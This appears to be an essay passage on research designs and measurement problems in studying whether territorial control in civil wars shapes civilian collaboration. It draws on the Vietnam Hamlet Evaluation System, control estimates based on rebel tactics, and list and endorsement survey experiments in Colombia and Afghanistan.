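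Sorting, in which people leave areas held by the side they oppose, produces a different kind of error. If rebels take over a village of 100 households, 60 of which favour them, and 30 of the other 40 flee, then 60 of the remaining 70 households favour the rebels. Rebel support has risen from 60 to 86 percent without anyone changing their mind.

The error grows if the refugees move to a town that the researcher is also studying. Suppose the government holds a town of 100 households that are evenly split. Once the 30 families arrive, rebel support there falls from 50 to 38 percent. The gap between the rebel village and the government town was 10 points before the takeover and is now 47. It widened only because 30 families moved, though it looks as if each side has persuaded the people under its rule.

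In practice, some opponents flee and others stay and hide their views. A Vietcong member in Long An said that some of the middle and rich peasants disliked the communists, but that anyone who opposed them would have to move to a government area, and probably couldn't afford Saigon. So they stayed and kept quiet. The historian John Shy found that during the American Revolution, where British forces hardly ever appeared, loyalists mostly fled or kept quiet, and some served in the rebel armies. A count of visible loyalists would have missed all of these people, but only those who fled had changed who lived there.

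The order of events can mislead about the direction of cause, because civilians can respond to control they merely expect. Suppose 20 percent of a village's households help the army while the rebels still hold the village. In May, word spreads that a large army force is coming, and the share rises to 45 percent. The army arrives in June, and by July the share is 60 percent. A researcher who compares May with July would attribute only a 15-point rise to the army's arrival, when the arrival and the rumour of it together raised the share by 40 points. Another, who notices that most of the rise came before the soldiers did, would wrongly conclude that the villagers' help brought the army in.

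In the occupied Soviet Union, between 10 and 20 percent of the partisans in 1944 had earlier collaborated with the Germans, and more people joined them as it became clear that Germany would lose. Since partisans fought behind German lines, these men had changed sides before the Red Army reached them, although some may have lived in districts where partisans already ruled.

### What each design has to assume

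Researchers can get closer to an answer in several ways, each of which replaces the implausible assumption that territorial control is random with one that might be true.

The simplest approach is to measure sympathy before the war and compare places that started out alike. This works only if the early measure captures the sympathies that matter later. In the model with a at 0 and b at 0.6, the false slope was 0.44. If an old election result captures half of the variation in sympathy, comparing villages with the same result lowers the slope only to 0.25, because the other half still biases it. The researcher may mistake the remaining slope for an effect of control.

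Using a list that state officials in revolutionary France drew up in July 1795 to assess the loyalties of villages in Ille-et-Vilaine, in Brittany, Roger Dupuy found that the local military balance and a village's position predicted its loyalty better than the preferences it had expressed between 1789 and 1792. Many staunchly republican villages had turned counter-revolutionary after the rebels took over the countryside. But in the entry for one village, Amanlis, the officials wrote that its patriotism seemed to have diminished and that its council no longer wrote, and then complained that communications were difficult. If officials sometimes took silence for disloyalty, their list partly recorded who controlled the roads, and it would then match control whatever the villagers thought.

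Observing the same village repeatedly rules out fixed traits, such as its mountains or its 1936 vote, as explanations for a change in its behaviour. The design still assumes that villages that changed hands would otherwise have followed the same trend as those that did not. This assumption fails if the army tends to retake places where opinion is already shifting in its favour. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) addresses a related problem by comparing the aftermath of military raids with that of detentions or arrests, after matching cases on location and on the earlier trend in roadside bombings. More bombings after the raids would suggest that civilians had begun to help the other side, since insurgents need help to make, move and plant the bombs. The study reports that its result supports this view. Matching on earlier trends helps, but it cannot account for a change of mood that has not yet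 led to any bombings.

Before-and-after comparisons also assume no anticipation, meaning that an event has no effect before it happens. *Estimating the Effects of Syrian Civil War* (2022) states this assumption in comparing Syria's development after the war with that of an artificial "Syria" built to resemble the real one before the fighting. The assumption is tolerable for a national economy but much harder to accept for civilian collaboration, because a farmer who has heard that an offensive is coming may change whom they feed before territorial control changes.

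An *instrument* is a factor that changes control and affects collaboration only through that change. The researcher compares places that differ in the instrument, then divides the difference in collaboration by the difference in control. If the instrument barely moves control, the researcher is dividing one small number by another, and chance differences can greatly distort the estimate. Whether a villager informs on the rebels is a yes-or-no outcome, and *Weak Identification in Discrete Choice Models* (2020) notes that statisticians understand this weakness much less well for such outcomes than in linear models, where they have studied it extensively.

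The harder condition to meet is that the instrument must affect collaboration only through control. Kikuta and colleagues warn against instruments that change an armed group's military capability, even if chance assigns them, which rules out military strength in the example of the two garrisons. A stronger group can also kill more effectively, so its strength affects violence by a route other than control. The same problem arises when the outcome is collaboration. *The Fortification Dilemma* (2024) uses declassified data from Iraq to study border fortifications that cut insurgents off from foreign supplies. Insurgents compensate, it argues, by cultivating support among local civilians. The fortifications therefore weaken the rebels but also lead them to seek civilian help, which could change collaboration even where control stays the same.

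Suppose that a is 0.3 and b is 0.6 in the equations. A border fence strengthens the government by one unit, but the rebels respond by treating civilians better, which lowers collaboration with the government by 0.2. A researcher who uses the fence as an instrument will estimate the effect of control on collaboration at 0.11 instead of the true 0.3, and will conclude that control has little effect.

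*Coercive Legacies* (Liu, 2024) tries to isolate the effect of rebel control in Zimbabwe. In 1975, during the war against white-minority rule in what was then Rhodesia, the rebel movement ZANU had to move its bases, for reasons Liu treats as unrelated to politics in the districts it went on to control. She uses the move as an instrument for where the rebels ruled. She acknowledges weaknesses in both this design and her ordinary regressions, but is reassured that their results agree. That agreement is stronger evidence if the two methods have different flaws than if the same local conditions bias both. Kikuta and colleagues add that if ZANU's fighters were weaker further from their foreign sponsors, distance from the border may have affected more than control, though they accept that this might not matter for the long-run political outcomes Liu studies.

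*Regression discontinuity* compares places just on either side of a line where control changes abruptly. It assumes that everything else changes gradually across the line, that whoever drew it wasn't following local politics, and that people did not cross it to live under the side they preferred. In October 2025, Kikuta and colleagues knew of no study that had used this design to measure the effect of territorial control. Researchers have used dividing lines to study related questions, such as whether the Vichy government's authority over part of France reduced resistance there. Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, re-examined that study and argued that only historical research can establish how a line came to be where it was, so a natural experiment is no more trustworthy than the history behind it. That seems right, so a map alone can't justify the design.

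Sudden outside shocks, such as a foreign patron withdrawing its troops, can change who rules a village for reasons that have nothing to do with the village. Such a shock can show whether control causes collaboration only if nobody there saw it coming and it changed nothing else that affects collaboration. But an event big enough to shift control in many places usually also changes what people expect of the whole war. In North Carolina, the American defeat at Camden in August 1780 made loyalists bolder. One veteran recalled that all but eight men in his militia company joined the other side. News of the defeat might have had this effect even where control had not changed. A researcher can partly separate the effect of control from the effect of news by comparing places that changed hands with places that heard the same news but did not change hands.

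Nearly all of these methods also treat each village as a separate case. Imbens notes that researchers typically assume one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and that this is often unreasonable. It would have been unreasonable in Ban Long, a village in the Mekong Delta. A former Vietcong recalled that the movement could freely hold meetings and recruit labour in Ban Long when it controlled Vinh Kim, a larger village nearby, but that its people in Ban Long had to worry about traitors when the government controlled Vinh Kim. A study that recorded only who controlled Ban Long would have missed the main reason behaviour there changed.

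### Terrain as an instrument

Terrain looks like the best natural candidate for an instrument, because it strongly affects control and, as Kalyvas points out, politics can't have shaped it. But to be a valid instrument, terrain must also affect collaboration only through control.

Suppose rebels control 80 percent of mountain villages and 20 percent of villages in the plain, and 60 percent of mountain households help them, compared with 30 percent in the plain. Dividing the 30-point difference in help by the 60-point difference in control gives an estimate that rebel control raises the share of households that help by 50 percentage points. But suppose mountain people already liked the rebels' politics better, which made them 15 points more likely to help under the same ruler. Then only 15 of the 30 points are due to control, and the true effect is 25 points (15/60). If mountain people were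 instead 15 points less likely to help under the same ruler, the true effect would be 75 points (45/60).

Terrain therefore fails as an instrument wherever mountain and plain already differed politically, but prewar election results may show the direction of the bias. In the Peloponnese, the mountains leaned right before the war, so comparing them with the plains would understate the effect of communist control on collaboration. This makes the Peloponnese better evidence for Kalyvas's argument than the general tendency of rebels to do well in the hills.

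However, mountain people differ in more than how they vote. When Kalyvas explains why the countryside suits insurgents, he mentions scattered settlements, which are hard to police and so affect control. He also mentions norms of honour that discourage informing, traditions of rebellion, and subsistence farming, which favours armed resistance more than wage labour does. These last three could lead people to help rebels, or at least shield them, whoever controls the village, so terrain could affect collaboration in ways that don't depend on control.

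The same difficulty affects his examples of places that rebelled twice. Many of Nicaragua's mountain districts backed the Sandinista guerrillas in the 1970s, then backed the contras against the Sandinista government. In Mozambique, RENAMO's insurgency against the ruling party, FRELIMO, took hold in the same areas where FRELIMO had fought the Portuguese. Kalyvas calls the Nicaraguan case a type of natural experiment, and it is hard to explain by loyalty to either party. But people in remote areas may have a lasting dislike of being ruled from the capital, whoever governs. That dislike, perhaps created by remoteness itself, would produce the same pattern.

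Terrain and distance are more useful when combined with a measure of earlier politics. A study of a region in northern Greece compared how many men from each village joined the communist-led resistance of 1942–4. Distance from the town where the incumbent army had its main base predicted this almost perfectly, with more men joining further away. The Communist Party's share of the 1936 vote was a bad predictor overall, though it seemed to account for the remaining differences between equally distant villages. This is about as close as terrain and distance come to isolating the effect of control, but it is not decisive. The resistance was fighting a foreign occupation, so a man could join without caring for communism, and the 1936 vote may have been a poor guide to who sympathised with the resistance.

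### What a convincing test must measure

A convincing test would begin by recording each household's sympathies before anyone had reason to expect a change of ruler. Without this record, a researcher can't tell whether people changed their sympathies or had always held them. Household records also let the researcher account for sorting. In the village where 30 families fled, a researcher who traced them would still count 60 rebel supporters among the original 100 households and would see that support had not changed.

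The test would then need a record of control while it lasted, detailed enough to show who could move around at night and when each side came and went. The record should also cover neighbouring villages, because of places like Ban Long. The researcher would also need to know why control changed. An army's arrival is useful for the test if a distant headquarters decided on it, but not if a villager sent for the army.

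Afterwards, the researcher would have to record what people did and, separately, what they privately thought. Liu's findings from Zimbabwe show that the two can differ widely. Decades after the war, people in ZANU's wartime strongholds were more likely than others to take part in visible activities for the ruling party, and less likely to protest. Political intimidation was also concentrated in these areas. Liu found that neither ethnic ties nor real support for the party explained people's behaviour, and concluded that fear was the more likely reason. A researcher who counted only attendance at rallies would have mistaken it for loyalty.

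## Measuring who controls a place

Researchers can apply Kalyvas's test of control to a village after the fighting by asking who could move around, collect taxes and draft young men there, by day and by night. They commonly use the answers to sort places into five zones. One side has full control in each of the two outer zones. In the next two, one side dominates but the other still gets in, and in the middle zone neither side dominates.

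The questions about movement are the safest. Questions about taxes and conscripts need more care, because giving food, labour or recruits is also a form of collaboration. If a researcher classes a village as rebel-held because its young men joined the rebels, and then finds that rebel-held villages supply more recruits, the finding simply follows from how the villages were classed. It is better to ask whether the rebels could have come to the village to conscript young men than how many joined.

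Nobody can ask people in thousands of villages these questions every month during a war. Kalyvas concluded in 2008 that researchers had no easy alternative to gathering the information directly, from every available source, or using ratings made by the warring sides. The best-known of these ratings come from Vietnam.

### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), an American programme, rated the security of South Vietnamese hamlets from January 1967 to January 1974. Every month, the American adviser in each district used a worksheet to grade each hamlet there from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 questions. The US National Archives (NARA) has collected the programme's working papers in *Hamlet Evaluation System Files* (2023).

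Nine questions dealt with security. They covered the local guerrilla unit, Vietcong forces from outside, recent attacks, the Vietcong's secret political organisation in the hamlet and surrounding village, and its subversive activity. They also covered the hamlet's own defences, help from friendly troops, and internal security. The other nine dealt with "development", covering local administration, the government's response to what people wanted, its propaganda, medical care, schools, welfare, self-help projects, public works and economic programmes.

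The programme turned the grades into numbers from 1 to 5 and added them up. A hamlet with a total of 81 or more was rated A, 63 to 80 B, 45 to 62 C, 27 to 44 D, and anything lower E. A, B and C hamlets counted as "relatively secure", and D and E hamlets as contested. If the Vietcong controlled a hamlet, the adviser recorded it as "VC" without grading it.

The instructions give the example of a hamlet with three As, four Bs and two Cs for security, and two Cs, four Ds and three Es for development. Its grades total 54, so it is rated C. If the two sets of grades were swapped, the hamlet would have good schools and clinics, but the Vietcong would come in at night to collect taxes. Its total would still be 54, and it would still count as relatively secure.

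Including civilian support in a measure of control is a more serious problem than including schools and clinics. According to the programme's definitions, the population of a relatively secure hamlet was "generally pro-GVN" (in favour of the South Vietnamese government), while the population of a VC hamlet "supports enemy forces". Even the security half of the form reflected civilian support. Voluntary informants were increasing in a typical D hamlet, and in a typical C hamlet the chief was getting useful information from them. A hamlet could therefore get a better grade because more of its people were informing on the Vietcong, so a study that used the grade to explain informing would partly be correlating informing with itself.

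It is hard to know how far this went, because the definitions described typical hamlets, while the 18 answers determined the actual grade. Researchers can avoid the overall grade by using the individual answers, a separate security score or a simpler South Vietnamese code, all of which are in the files. The South Vietnamese code has four values: secure day and night, secure by day only, contested, and Vietcong-controlled. It is much closer to the test a fieldworker would use. Later, a Defense Department task force used about ten of the answers to sort hamlets into categories such as government control, Vietcong control and "influenced by both sides".

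### What the auditors found

In August 1967 the Simulmatics Corporation, a private contractor working for the army, began checking the advisers' grades. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports the results. The team questioned advisers in 40 districts, and Vietnamese interviewers spoke to 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The team then converted the interviews into HES grades and compared them with the advisers' own.

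The advisers' overall grades had a correlation of 0.35 with grades based on the hamlet chiefs' answers, and only 0.07 with grades based on the residents' answers. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 no relation.) The residents' grade was within one letter of the adviser's in 69 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 percent. Agreement was higher on the security questions, where the advisers' grades had a correlation of 0.53 with both the chiefs' and the analysts' grades. On development, the correlations were 0.30 with the chiefs' grades and 0.14 with the analysts'.

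Pool and colleagues judged the system basically sound for tracking trends from the national level down to the district, but they did not trust its individual indicators for a single hamlet. This limits its use in research on collaboration, which usually needs data on individual hamlets.

The 0.53 correlation for security could be too high or too low. Eighteen of the 40 advisers named village and hamlet chiefs as a source, so in some places the adviser and the auditors may have relied on the same chief, which would raise the correlation. The interviewers also did not visit any E or VC hamlets because it was too dangerous. Leaving out one end of a scale tends to lower a correlation, and nobody checked the grades where the Vietcong were strongest.

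The advisers also had trouble observing those places. Of the 11 who considered security in their district low, seven had visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets, compared with six of the other 28 who answered. Three-quarters of all the advisers relied on the district chief, who was a government official, and more than half spoke no Vietnamese. The errors were therefore probably not random, because the grade was more likely to rest on what the government's own people said where the government's control was weakest.

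The audit also showed that advisers were applying different standards. From July 1969, advisers reported facts instead of grades in a revised version, and a computer applied the same rules to every hamlet. It used Bayesian scoring, which starts with a probability for each grade and adjusts it using the answers. The computer scored narrow subjects such as enemy military presence or education, combined these scores into broader ones for security, politics and social and economic conditions, and then combined those into one overall rating. The ratings became more consistent but still included schools.

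In January 1971 the programme changed the scoring again to give more weight to political factors, including the Vietcong's local organisation and its use of terrorism. After the American advisers withdrew in 1972, Vietnamese officials supplied the reports. A hamlet's rating could therefore change in either year because of new rules or new raters, even if control of the hamlet had not changed. Advisers answered some questions only once a quarter, and the files repeat those answers for the months in between, which can make a hamlet look more stable than it was.

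Researchers have still used the HES heavily because hardly any other war has left monthly records of so many small places. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, for example, uses it to study killings.

### District ratings and datasets of many wars

NATO's mission in Afghanistan later used a similar system. It assessed governance, security, infrastructure, the economy and communications in each of the country's roughly 400 districts, then placed each district in one of five classes, from government control to insurgent control. SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction, published the totals. Combining these factors has the same drawback as in the HES. Districts are also much larger than hamlets, so a single rating could cover both a government garrison in the district town and the surrounding countryside run by the Taliban.

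By late 2018, the share of districts under government control or influence had fallen to just over half. The mission then stopped making the assessments and told SIGAR that they were of limited use to its commander. Whether or not that was the real reason, researchers who depend on a belligerent's ratings can lose them if the belligerent decides to stop producing them.

Datasets that cover many wars usually lack local detail. One widely used dataset records whether each rebel group held any territory and how effectively it ruled there, but not which villages it held or when. Other researchers use distance from the capital as a proxy for control, which varies from place to place but doesn't change during a war.

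Jacob Aronson and his co-authors had coders read the media reports behind a database of violent events and record who attacked and who held the place afterwards. Anders (2019), in *Territorial control in civil wars*, considered the results fine-grained and usable across wars, but noted that they took a lot of labour and that the data had not yet been released. Kikuta and colleagues list a 2024 study of territorial control by Aronson and others among recent work that could help explain how groups come to hold territory.

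Measures based on reports of attacks miss changes of control that happen without an attack. Civilians' attitudes might have mattered most in these peaceful transfers, if the weaker side left because nobody would help it stay.

### Guessing control from how rebels fight

Therese Anders's method, published in 2020, estimates control from the tactics rebels use. It draws on *How Armed Groups Fight* (2015), in which de la Calle and Sanchez Cuenca argue that rebels who hold territory can set up camps, train recruits and use heavier weapons, so they fight differently from rebels who have to stay underground. Anders expects mostly terrorist attacks where the government is strong, ambushes and small battles where the rebels are strong but not secure, and little violence of any kind where either side has full control.

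She divides the country into hexagonal cells about 28 kilometres across and gives each cell a monthly score for its exposure to terrorism and another for its exposure to conventional fighting. Nearby and recent events count most. An event 20 kilometres from the cell's centre gets half weight, and one more than about 28 kilometres away gets none. She then classifies each cell in each month as quiet, mostly terrorism, mostly conventional fighting, or a similar amount of both.

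A hidden Markov model connects these four visible types of month to the five zones of control, which nobody observes directly. It uses two sets of probabilities. The first gives the chance of seeing each type of month in each zone. Anders assumes, for example, that a cell under full control by either side will be quiet 60 percent of the time. The second gives the chance that a cell will move from one zone to another from month to month. She adapted these probabilities from changes of control that Kalyvas recorded in the Greek Civil War. The model then finds the most likely sequence of zones over the whole period.

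Suppose a cell has a month of mostly terrorism followed by a quiet month, and every zone is equally likely at the start. The best path to full government control begins in the contested zone closer to the government. Its score is 0.6 (the chance of seeing mostly terrorism there) × 0.625 (the chance of moving from there to full government control) × 0.6 (the chance of a quiet month under full government control), or 0.225. The best path to full rebel control scores only 0.026, so the model codes the quiet month as full government control. If the first month had brought mostly conventional fighting, the rebel path would have scored 0.090 and the government path 0.066, and the model would have narrowly coded the same quiet month as full rebel control.

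A cell that is always quiet is harder to classify. In Anders's model, full government control has a 37.5 percent chance of lasting from one month to the next, and full rebel control a 25 percent chance. Over twelve quiet months, this difference makes unbroken government control about 86 times as likely as unbroken rebel control. A stronghold that rebels had run peacefully for years would therefore look like government territory, unless the researcher specified in the model at the outset who held it. Anders accepts that she probably underestimates how much of Colombia the FARC rebels controlled in the late 1990s and early 2000s, because their strongholds would have been quiet.

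The probabilities are also questionable. It seems unlikely that a place under full government control in Colombia had only a 37.5 percent chance of still being under full government control a month later.

Anders tested the estimates in two countries. In Colombia she used deforestation, because the FARC had restricted logging and had to give up its strongholds after the 2016 peace agreement. Forest loss that year was more likely in cells where the model showed a shift towards the government, which is encouraging but indirect evidence for the estimates. A shift of one zone was associated with a rise in the predicted chance of deforestation from 5.6 to 9.1 percent.

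Anders compared the estimates for north-eastern Nigeria with a map of control based on ACLED, a database of conflict events. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.35. The model picked up the collapse of Boko Haram's territory in 2015 and 2016, but it showed more full rebel control and less contested ground than the map. The map was also rough. It assigned a cell to the government after six months without violence, and she thinks it probably understated Boko Haram's control in 2014. On this evidence, researchers can use the method to follow the broad course of a war but not to determine who ran a particular village. *Latent Control* (2021), a blog post, describes a similar model for all of Afghanistan.

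The estimates may also partly reflect sympathy for the rebels, which is a problem when using them to study collaboration. Anders expects less terrorism near rebel strongholds partly because rebels do not want to hurt their supporters or drive them to inform. But rebels may also avoid bombing a friendly town that the government controls. If they ambush patrols outside it instead, the model will shift its estimate for the town towards rebel control. The hexagonal cells are also large enough to put Ban Long and Vinh Kim, the neighbouring villages in the Mekong Delta, in the same cell.

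### What errors do to the answer

Random error in measuring control makes its effect on collaboration look smaller than it is. The error spreads out the control scores without changing how much civilians collaborate, so the fitted line is flatter. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. If the true effect of control is 0.3 and the control score has a reliability of 0.7, the estimated effect will average 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

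The Simulmatics audit gives a rough idea of how large this problem might be in the HES. If the advisers and the hamlet chiefs were equally reliable judges of security and made unrelated mistakes, the correlation of 0.53 between their judgments would equal the reliability of each. A true effect of 0.3 would then appear as 0.16. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, so this is only an illustration.

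A control score that includes support, or collaboration itself, can push the estimate the other way. Suppose collaboration has no effect on control, and everything else that influences collaboration varies as much as control does. Suppose also that the rating adds half of a village's collaboration score to its control score, much as an HES adviser might have given a hamlet credit for its informants.

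| What the rating contains | Estimate if the true effect is 0.3 | Estimate if control has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Control, measured perfectly | 0.30 | 0 |
| Control with random error (reliability 0.7) | 0.21 | 0 |
| Control plus half of collaboration | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Control plus half of collaboration, with the same random error | 0.42 | 0.30 |

With the last of these ratings, a researcher would find an effect of 0.30 even if control had no effect, the same result they would find with a perfect rating if the true effect were 0.30.

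Random error is the easier problem to fix. If researchers have a second measure of control whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, they can estimate the first measure's reliability and correct for it. A score contaminated by what civilians think or do has to be rebuilt from data that do not depend on either, such as where troops slept and which roads officials could use at night.

When a researcher tests whether prewar sympathy predicts control, control is the outcome, so random error in measuring it makes the estimate less precise but does not shrink it on average. Noisy data on control therefore bias results against Kalyvas's claim but not against the rival one. Contamination can make the evidence for both claims look stronger than it is, because a rating of control that already includes sympathy will make sympathy appear to have won the territory.

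## Measuring what civilians want and what they do

A rice farmer in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa could find himself at a midnight rally, pretending to be outraged while a communist organiser watched. The next morning he might send his children to the new government school and go to vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The Vietcong would report that 90 percent of the villagers supported the revolution, and the village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-communist candidates.

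Kalyvas quotes this description, from a book by Herrington, in *A Theory of Irregular War I*. Herrington was describing how things typically went, so the percentages are illustrative. But if both reports were accurate, at least 85 percent of the villagers had backed both sides within a day. The reports could be accurate counts of what people did and still not show what the farmer wanted.

The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, which means publicly stating a preference one does not hold because stating the true one would be dangerous or otherwise harmful. Kuran argues that people find this uncomfortable, which suggests that many would give researchers their real opinion if they could do so safely.

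The safe opinion to express usually depends on who is in charge. If a researcher asked people in different villages which side they preferred, whichever side controlled a village would tend to look popular there, and fear alone could produce those answers.

### Letters the censors opened

Private letters seem to avoid the problem, since people write them to friends and relatives without being asked for their opinion. Officials of the Vichy government in wartime France opened and read such letters. In the Montpellier region, they found 4,352 letters from December 1943 that mentioned acts Vichy listed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 (91 percent) were hostile to the resistance and 142 (3 percent) were sympathetic. Kalyvas, who takes the figures from the historian Kedward, notes that they contradict what observers had assumed about French opinion, but adds that such data are rarely fully reliable.

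The main difficulty is that the letter writers chose what to mention. If they suspected that officials might open their letters, opponents of the resistance could safely complain about it, while sympathisers had good reason to avoid the subject. For the two groups to have been equally large, opponents would have had to be 28 times as likely as sympathisers to mention an attack. That ratio is high but perhaps not absurd, since praising "terrorists" could be very dangerous and saying nothing carried no risk. If opponents were only five times as likely to mention an attack, sympathisers would have made up about 15 percent of the people with a view, instead of 3 percent.

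It is also unclear what the hostile writers objected to. A person could hate the occupation and still resent a resistance attack that brought reprisals on their village. So the letters are decent evidence that many people in the region disliked the resistance's actions at the end of 1943, but poor evidence of how many wanted the resistance to lose.

Censored mail might be better for tracking changes in opinion, provided the censors opened letters in the same way each month. But people become less afraid of a government that is losing control, so a rise in letters sympathetic to the rebels could just mean that writers had become bolder.

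### Hiding one answer among several

Survey researchers have tried to make sensitive questions safer to answer. Imai, Blair and Lyall (2013), in *Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments*, distinguish methods by how they conceal the answer. In randomised response, a chance event such as a private die roll determines whether the respondent answers the real question. In a list experiment, respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, and in an endorsement experiment, they give their opinion of something else, such as a policy, that a group is said to endorse.

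In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides the sample in two. One half hears three harmless statements and says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half hears the same three plus a sensitive one. Suppose the first group agrees with 1.40 statements on average and the second with 1.65. Because the groups were split at random, the extra 0.25 should come from the added statement, which implies that 25 percent of people agree with it. If 45 percent say they agree when asked directly, direct questioning overstates support by 20 points.

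This works only if people count honestly and if the extra statement doesn't change how they feel about the other three. The total must also hide each person's view of the sensitive statement. A total of "zero" reveals that the person rejects it, so researchers choose harmless statements for which few people would accept all three or reject all three.

Careless answers can also bias the estimate. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on the three-item list and 2 on the four-item list. This half-item difference pulls the estimate towards 50 percent, whatever people really think. Forgetting items on the longer list would lower the estimate.

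The method is also imprecise, because the harmless statements add a lot of noise. Suppose 1,000 people take part and their totals have a standard deviation of 0.9. The estimate of 25 percent then has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Asking all 1,000 people directly would reduce the margin to about 3 points, but they might not answer truthfully. The list method's margin grows further when a researcher divides the sample by who controls each place, which is the comparison needed here.

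### What Colombians said about the army

For years, surveys in Colombia had found that almost 70 percent of people trusted the military, and the answers were similar even in areas that the guerrillas controlled. This was hard to reconcile with the hearts-and-minds view that an army does badly where people don't support it. Either the army didn't need much support, or people were not saying what they thought.

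*Does Counterinsurgent Success Match Social Support?* (Matanock and García-Sánchez 2018) tested the second possibility with a May 2010 survey of 1,900 adults in 45 municipalities, of whom 1,423 took part in the list experiment. The sensitive item was whether the military should have "more freedom to defend the nation in the way they see fit". The other three items were a South American central bank, a special tax for neighbourhood parks, and more influence for conservative ideology. One group of 474 people heard all four items, and a second group of 949 heard only the three harmless ones. In the second group, 474 people also answered the military question directly.

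The interviewers had to tell respondents that American government agencies might use the data. Since the United States was allied with Colombia's government, respondents could easily have imagined their answers reaching the Colombian army.

| Who controlled the municipality | Support when asked directly (%) | Support estimated from the list (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All municipalities | 51.9 | 31.3 | 20.5 |
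| State | 53.4 | 36.1 | 17.3 |
| Paramilitaries | 48.2 | 29.6 | 18.6 |
| Guerrillas | 54.6 | 4.1 | 50.5 |

Direct answers barely varied with who controlled the area. If anything, people under the guerrillas expressed slightly more support for the army than people under the state. In the list estimates, however, support for the army was 32 points lower under the guerrillas. A researcher with only the direct answers would have concluded that control and opinion were unrelated.

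The gap between the two kinds of answer therefore varied with control, but the 4.1 percent estimate is imprecise because fewer than a tenth of the respondents lived in guerrilla-controlled municipalities. The true figure there could be anywhere from zero to about 30 percent. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the gap 33 points wider under the guerrillas than under the state, give or take 32 points. A regression that also accounts for coca growing and military operations gives stronger evidence of this difference. In it, list-measured support is about 43 points lower under guerrilla control than under state control, with a standard error of 11, while direct answers are almost the same.

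To check whether the list format itself had lowered the numbers, Matanock and García-Sánchez used the same method to ask whether violence against the armed forces was justified. The list gave 8.8 percent and the direct question 7.1 percent, so lists don't always produce lower figures. The check is not conclusive, because people might have hidden their approval of violence when asked directly and also lost count on the longer list, and the two errors could have cancelled out. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the result in guerrilla areas, since they would have pulled the estimate up towards 50 percent.

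People living under guerrilla control exaggerated their support for the army, although fear of the guerrillas might be expected to make them hide it. Matanock and García-Sánchez explain that guerrilla control in Colombia was dominant but never total. The army could still enter these places, and it treated some of their inhabitants as enemies. An officer who had served in a guerrilla-controlled municipality recalled telling his soldiers that they had to hate the civilians there. In February 2010, three months before the survey, army units had killed civilians and falsely labelled them guerrilla fighters. Because the interviewers seemed linked to the government, respondents had reason to worry about how the army would react to their answers. They might have understated their support for the army to interviewers linked to the guerrillas.

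Many people in these municipalities may have disliked both sides, so low support for the army does not necessarily mean sympathy for the guerrillas. The item is also about military autonomy, and a person could like the army while wanting civilians to supervise it. Matanock and García-Sánchez tried to measure support for the FARC with a separate list, but the added item changed how people answered the others, so they could not use the results.

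The list also does not show whether guerrilla control or low support for the army came first. Support might be low under the guerrillas because they had provided order and lent peasants money, or because they had settled where people already distrusted the army. Coca is another possible explanation, since growers had their own reasons to dislike soldiers who destroyed their crops, and coca growing and armed-group control tended to occur in the same places. In coca-growing municipalities, the direct and list figures were 51 and 17 percent, compared with 52 and 35 percent elsewhere.

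The evidence that seems to favour Kalyvas most comes from places where the army was fighting. List-measured support for the army was 48 percent in municipalities with military operations in the previous year and 25 percent in those without. Where there were operations, the direct figure was only 4 points higher than the list measure. Matanock and García-Sánchez suggest that people back the side they expect to win, which would mean that sympathy as well as behaviour had followed the army. But the army may have chosen to operate where it already had support, and some of its opponents may have left. In the regression, the difference shrinks to 12 points with a standard error of 10, so the true difference may be zero.

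### Asking about prisons to learn about the Taliban

An endorsement experiment measures attitudes toward an armed group without asking people what they think of it. Everyone rates the same policy, but the researcher tells some respondents, chosen at random, that a particular group proposed it. Suppose people rate a prison reform 3.4 out of 5 when no group is named, 3.3 when it comes from the Taliban, and 2.9 when it comes from foreign forces. Naming the foreign forces lowers the rating by 0.5 and naming the Taliban lowers it by 0.1, so people apparently think worse of the foreign forces. The experiment does not measure what percentage of people support either side.

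Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used this method in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan. The design details and figures given here come from their earlier working paper, *Support for Combattants* (2011). An Afghan firm interviewed 2,754 men aged 16 or over in January and February 2011, after negotiating access with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. The men were asked about four proposals: prison reform, direct elections to district councils, reform of the election commission and a stronger anti-corruption office. Each proposal was presented with no endorsement, an endorsement from the Taliban, or one from "foreign forces", meaning the NATO-led mission, ISAF.

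The policies had to be similar enough to combine, and familiar enough that people wouldn't learn anything about them from an endorsement. Opinion on them had to be divided so that an endorsement could shift it. Both sides also had to have actually endorsed them, and such policies must have been hard to find because the two sides were at war.

The method also assumes that naming a group affects people's answers only through their feelings about the group. This is a problem for research on control because a Taliban proposal to build prisons may sound more realistic in a district that the Taliban already run. People there might rate the proposal more highly because they expect it to happen, and the measure of sympathy would then reflect control.

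The method also didn't remove all pressure on respondents. On average, three people besides the respondent and the interviewer were present at each interview. In Now Zad, a district of Helmand where an ISAF operation had weakened the Taliban without driving them out, many men refused to answer. The working paper attributes this to fear of the Taliban, so these men evidently thought it was risky to answer even a question about a Taliban proposal.

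In the survey, an estimated 162 villages leaned towards the Taliban and 42 towards ISAF. These figures are imprecise because the interviewers spoke to only nine men in a smaller village, or about three for each version of a question. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, comparing two groups of three gives a margin of error of nearly two points on a five-point scale. Lyall and his co-authors used a statistical model that combines responses on the four policies and uses information from other villages in the same district. This makes the estimates more stable but pulls each village's estimate towards the district average.

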